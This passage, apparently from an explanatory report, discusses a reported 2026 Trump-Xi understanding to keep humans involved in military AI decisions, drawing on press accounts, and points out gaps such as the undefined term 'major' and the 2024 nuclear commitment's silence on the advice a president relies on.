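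The broadest claim about military AI was made only in speech. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

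China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is one president's proposal, and it does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

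Even if both governments mean what Bessent described, much depends on what counts as "major". A drone firing at an apparent missile over a strait is not a major operation, but it could start one. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has asked both governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the term for different degrees of autonomy (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Jiang also wants an explicit ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems by itself.

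The 2024 nuclear commitment has a similar gap. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and advice a president would rely on to make it. A president who only had time to accept a program's advice would still be complying with the commitment.
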